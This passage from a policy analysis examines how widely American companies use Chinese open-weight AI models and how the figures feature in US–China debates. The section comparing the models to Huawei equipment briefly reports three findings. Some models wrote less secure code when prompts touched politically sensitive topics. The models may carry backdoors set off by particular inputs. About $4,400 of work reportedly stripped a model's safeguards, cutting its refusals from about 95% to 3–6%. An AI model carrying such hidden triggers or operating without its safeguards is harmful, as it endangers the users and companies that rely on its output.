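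Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers buy directly from AI developers. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's market share in the same index was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

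The 6.1% figure is a rough guide to the use of Chinese models. Some of those customers may use the platforms only for American models, while others may rent ordinary servers to run Qwen and not appear in the figure. It also counts each company equally, regardless of how much it spends. But it covers a broader group of businesses than OpenRouter's users, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most American companies pay for Chinese models.

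The gap in revenue is even wider. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year by July. Nolan reports that DeepSeek earned $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $120 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the two American companies' revenue, even though DeepSeek's models lead OpenRouter. All three companies' figures include customers outside the United States, and OpenAI's include millions of ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

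Low prices explain part of this. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash was the third most used model on OpenRouter in the November week, with 12.2 trillion tokens. In August, Z.ai announced prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, that week's use would have cost customers between $1.8 million and $6.1 million, probably close to the lower figure because most tokens are input. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $1.9 billion a week.

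Spending understates how much companies use Chinese models because those models are cheaper. Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company divided its tokens equally between a Chinese model and one of those American models, the Chinese model would account for 29% of the bill at a 60% lower price and 9% at a 90% lower price.

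Self-hosting widens the gap, because the model's developer may receive nothing. Thomson Reuters, the information company, announced in August 2026 that an in-house model adapted from Qwen would take over document-review work that had run on Claude. Anthropic loses that revenue, but Alibaba does not necessarily gain any. If Thomson Reuters runs the model on its own or rented servers, token counts like OpenRouter's would not include the work either. Airbnb's use of Qwen is also missing from both developer revenue and these token counts.

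Revenue understates the importance of Chinese models. OpenRouter's token shares probably overstate their place in American business, because they come from the customers most likely to shop around. But those shares also exclude self-hosting, which only open-weight models allow. No one has published a reliable estimate of self-hosted use. Aubakirova and colleagues note that companies most often self-host small models, which are Qwen's strength.

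### What people use themselves

Chinese models have a small share of direct chatbot use. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, found that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites worldwide in August 2025, so Chinese models received at most about 7%. Luong points out that this count leaves out visits through phone apps.

A survey by the polling firm SSRS, cited by Quartz, found that 52% of Americans used an AI service every week, with 36% using ChatGPT, 26% Google's Gemini and 14% Microsoft's Copilot. The survey cannot show which models other companies use in their products. For example, a traveller who asks Airbnb's assistant for help may be using Qwen without knowing it.

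### Research papers

Scientific papers offer a way around the self-hosting problem, because authors usually name the models they used, wherever they ran them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for model names, then used software to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or whose authors had used one only to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a model in their research.

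The most informative papers are those that used a single family of models, because the researchers had to choose one. Papers that compare many models tend to include Qwen by default. In the first half of 2026, 22.0% of the single-family papers used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. OpenAI's GPT models were still first at 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

Much of Qwen's share comes from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that, among 2026 papers that used only one model family, 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the estimate was 9.2%, compared with 18.5% for other open-weight models.

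The 9.2% covers researchers everywhere outside China, not just in the United States. Researchers also have different needs from companies. They often want a model they can inspect and keep unchanged so that others can repeat the work, and few have to serve millions of customers cheaply. Still, the difference between 22.0% and 9.2% is a reason to be careful with worldwide figures for Qwen, including its downloads, which may depend just as much on users in China.

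### The measures side by side

None of these measures covers American AI use as a whole. The highest percentages come from the narrowest groups.

| Measure | Share of what | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casado's estimate, corrected | Startups pitching to Andreessen Horowitz | August 2025 | 16–24% use a Chinese open-weight model |
| OpenRouter, open-weight models only | Tokens of the ten most used open-weight models, worldwide | January 2026 | 72.7% Chinese |
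| OpenRouter, all models | All tokens on the platform, worldwide | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% Chinese open-weight on average |
| OpenRouter, all models | All tokens on the platform, worldwide | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% Chinese |
| OpenRouter, American companies | Tokens they send through the platform | February to July 2026 | 30–46% Chinese, or about 60% in later reports |
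| Ramp's spending data | Ramp customers that pay for AI | July 2026 | 6.1% pay for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models |
| Website visits | Visits to the main chatbot sites, worldwide | August 2025 | At most 7% Chinese |
| Research papers | Papers using one model family, with no visible link to China | January to June 2026 | 9.2% use a Chinese open-weight model |

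## How the figures are used in US-China arguments

Members of Congress who want to restrict Chinese models say that American companies rely heavily on them. Chinese newspapers that want to promote the models say the same, and American startups that want to keep using them cite this reliance as a reason not to restrict them. All three groups draw on a few figures and company examples.

### The comparison with Huawei

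The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere believe that AI is beginning to follow the same pattern as equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In the foreword to their November 2026 report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they recall that the House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

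The chairmen are right that price and adequate quality drove both purchases, but a model is much easier to replace than a radio on a cell tower. A company can load a different model onto the same servers, then has to adjust and test it. DoorDash expected that work to take six months at most, and the chairmen write that replacing models "can take months of work". Smalley reports their warning that removal could take years and cost taxpayers billions, but DoorDash's estimates don't support a warning on that scale.

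Telecoms equipment needs updates and spare parts from its maker, but a downloaded model keeps working even if Alibaba changes its terms or stops publishing models. Because Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, far less data can reach China.

The chairmen have a stronger case on two other points. First, a model's origin is hard to trace. An inspector can find a Huawei radio by examining the equipment, but anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, as Anysphere's customers discovered. Second, hosting a model in America gives no protection against the behaviour it has already learned. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A letter from Senator Cotton's office warns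 that Chinese models may contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs, and that auditing gives only limited assurance.

How much a flaw in a model's output matters depends on the task. A poor summary of an Airbnb support call wastes a few minutes, while insecure code written with Cursor could end up in many companies' products.

The foreword also covers hacking. An American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Bot Mutiny puts the cost of removing most of the model's safeguards at an estimated $4,400, after which the model refused only 3–6% of requests instead of about 95%. This is a serious danger, but it has little to do with American companies' dependence on Chinese models, because an attacker can download the model whether or not a company like DoorDash uses it.

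The chairmen cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on the leading repository to support their finding that these models are widely used across the American economy. The figure appears to be Hugging Face's, which covers downloads worldwide.

### What the chairmen propose

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme. On the day they published the report, the chairmen urged President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

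They also want a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models and other components in a product. Of all the proposals, these follow most directly from the investigation. If Anysphere had published such a list for Composer 2, its customers would have known about Kimi from the start. But a supplier can list only what it knows, and it can leave out a model's parent if it wants to hide it.

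The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A single compromised model in a sensitive system could do great harm, so the case for these bans doesn't depend on how many companies use the models. The Pentagon already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to Cotton's letter. Other parts of the government have been less strict. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

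Other recommendations would penalise copying. They follow a September assessment by three US security agencies that six leading Chinese developers had harvested the outputs of American models on an industrial scale.

### What Chinese developers learn from American use

*Two Loops*, the Review Commission staff paper that repeated the 80% figure, makes a more substantial argument about why adoption matters. Luong describes two cycles. In the first, low prices and open weights attract many users to Chinese models, wide use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots use cheap models and generate data that developers can use to improve the models further. Luong argues that American chip export limits mainly address the first cycle and do little about the second.

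The first cycle is weakest where the use is private. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but Alibaba can't see how Airbnb uses its self-hosted models, so Alibaba can't learn which answers were bad.

Chinese developers can learn from open release in other ways. Engineers publish derivatives and research papers, report faults, and adapt software such as vLLM to run the models well. Some users also send their requests straight to the Chinese developer, which receives money and data. Luong cites more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. These are better evidence for the first cycle than Airbnb's fine-tuned model, because other people can study a published derivative.

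Developers also have reasons other than learning from users to release weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill, attention from investors and new hires, and business for Chinese cloud services. It also points out that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models. An American company that self-hosts Qwen supplies its own chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, similarly describe Chinese support for open weights as a response to the shortage of computing power.

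The second cycle could be important for industrial competition, but it depends on data from China's own industry, so it would continue even if every American company stopped using Qwen.

### The case for American open-weight models

Nathan Lambert, who compiled the download record with Florian Brand, also leads the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, which uses the data to argue that the United States should build more and better open-weight models. The data suit this argument well because downloads and derivatives are best at measuring whether developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese models. Lambert doesn't also need to show that American companies would struggle without those models.

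Briefly's *The US Needs an Open Source AI Intervention to Beat China* describes the basic worry that the most advanced American models are closed, while researchers and engineers increasingly turn to Chinese open-weight ones. American open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, but they rank below the best Chinese ones. More American releases will therefore not win over many users unless they are better or cheaper to run.

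The idea has broad industry support. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, published a letter asking policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid restricting them prematurely. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), argues that a strong open ecosystem matters more to American leadership than any single model.

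According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of a model once they release it, and modified versions are hard to trace. The chairmen make the same complaint about Chinese models, but it applies equally to American ones. An American programme would give companies an alternative to Qwen, but it would not make it easier to find out what is inside a product.

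Congress has taken up part of this agenda in a bill that advanced in September, which would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight models in general would favour closed models in the US and let other countries lead in open ones.

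### The startups' letter and its use in China

Two days before the industry letter, a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Nearly 200 companies had joined the appeal. The best-known were Y Combinator, a startup investor, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company.

In their letter, the startup founders wrote that "American leadership requires two things": excellent American open-weight models and continued access to the open models already available worldwide, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, which quotes Politico. The letter named Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 among the models that should stay available, according to IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026; roughly "200 Silicon Valley startups jointly oppose a White House ban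 on Chinese open-source AI models"). The founders argued that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence", because American startups would pay more and have less choice while their foreign competitors kept using the models. The association asked for targeted safeguards instead.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, went further in an interview, saying a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once. He expected startups would have to use expensive closed models such as Anthropic's, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) (roughly "Nearly 200 US startups jointly petition Trump").

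Doshi's prediction is compatible with DoorDash's expectation that it could switch most of its uses quickly, because Doshi was talking about prices and DoorDash was describing the engineering work. A startup might be able to switch to Claude in an afternoon and still go out of business because it can't afford Claude's prices. But hundreds of immediate failures seem unlikely, because some startups could use American open-weight models, which Doshi's prediction leaves out. The signatories also have an obvious interest in cheap models. Their letter shows that they value access to Chinese models, but not how much they use them.

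People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) described the letter as "a vote of confidence from the global technology industry" in China's open-source AI. The Communist Party newspaper reported the startups' request for continued access but left out the other half of their position, that the United States needs world-leading open-weight models of its own. That omission made the letter seem a stronger endorsement than it was.

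People's Daily also wrote that Chinese models account for more than 30% of weekly token use among American enterprises, with a peak of 46%. These are CNBC's OpenRouter figures, but People's Daily, like some American headlines, did not name the platform. Two days later, *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), in another Chinese state newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, cited both the startups' letter and the one signed by Nvidia and Microsoft.

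### Are closed American models losing ground?

In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams (2026) suggests that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* similarly argues that the AI race also depends on who uses the models, and says Chinese models offer roughly 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost.

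Others expect companies to give some work to open models and keep paying for closed ones. DoorDash's leadership plans to leave its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown expects more large companies to do the same. The spending data fit this view so far, since Ramp found no drop in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic as open models grew.

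But the dividing line can move. Thomson Reuters planned to move professional document review, which isn't trivial work, from Claude to a model based on Qwen. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Closed developers look safe as long as enough customers will pay extra for the best model, which depends on how much better it is than open ones.

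Companies that rely on closed American models also depend on decisions in Washington. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators warned that such unpredictable restrictions give companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A self-hosted Qwen model is safer than a closed American one for a company worried about suddenly losing access.

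### Disclosure rules in Washington

In July 2026, American officials were considering purchasing limits and security warnings as alternatives to a ban. They had also looked at adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing as a way to block American access to the developers' technology. Zhipu's case suggests that listing does not block access, because the company was already on the list when Vercel's customers quickly adopted its GLM-5.2 model.

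By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", with only a limited number of Chinese ones. Chesky had said that Airbnb relied a lot on Qwen, but he was talking about the customer service agent in 2025, while the newer statement covers all of Airbnb's AI.

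A disclosure rule would finally provide a count of American companies that know they use Chinese models, but it would not show how dependent they are on them. Airbnb would have to post the same notice whether Qwen handled 1% of its AI work or 90%. Companies' reactions might be more informative. If many dropped the models within weeks to avoid embarrassment, they can't have been very dependent on them.

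### Export limits and licences from China

Chinese officials have been considering limits of their own. Potkin reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The limits might apply only to future models. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping publicly called for encouraging open source.

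On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* shows that the rules were a draft, although a Fortune headline on Chan's *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) presented them as already in force. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

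China's draft export rules would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Most AI technology would remain free to export, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the account also said the two companies had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Chinese officials therefore don't appear to be planning a general halt to open releases.

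The draft controls would cover transferring the weights of restricted models or running those models on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and developers' online services, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

No export rule can take back the copies of Qwen that Airbnb already has. But models become outdated quickly, and if Alibaba could not release the weights of a future version, Airbnb would have to keep using the old one, switch to another developer's model, or send guests' questions to Alibaba. The last option would create the kind of dependence the House chairmen fear, because a Chinese company would receive the data and could cut off the service.

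New licences could also give Chinese developers more power over their American users. The chairmen write that some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta, an American company, set a similar condition in 2023, when its Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Terms also vary among recent Chinese releases.

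A company such as DoorDash, which has paid Chinese developers nothing, would become an ordinary customer if it had to pay a licence fee. The fees would add to the developer's revenue, and the developer could raise the price of its next version. Competition would limit the increase, because DoorDash has many other models to choose from if a developer asks for too much.
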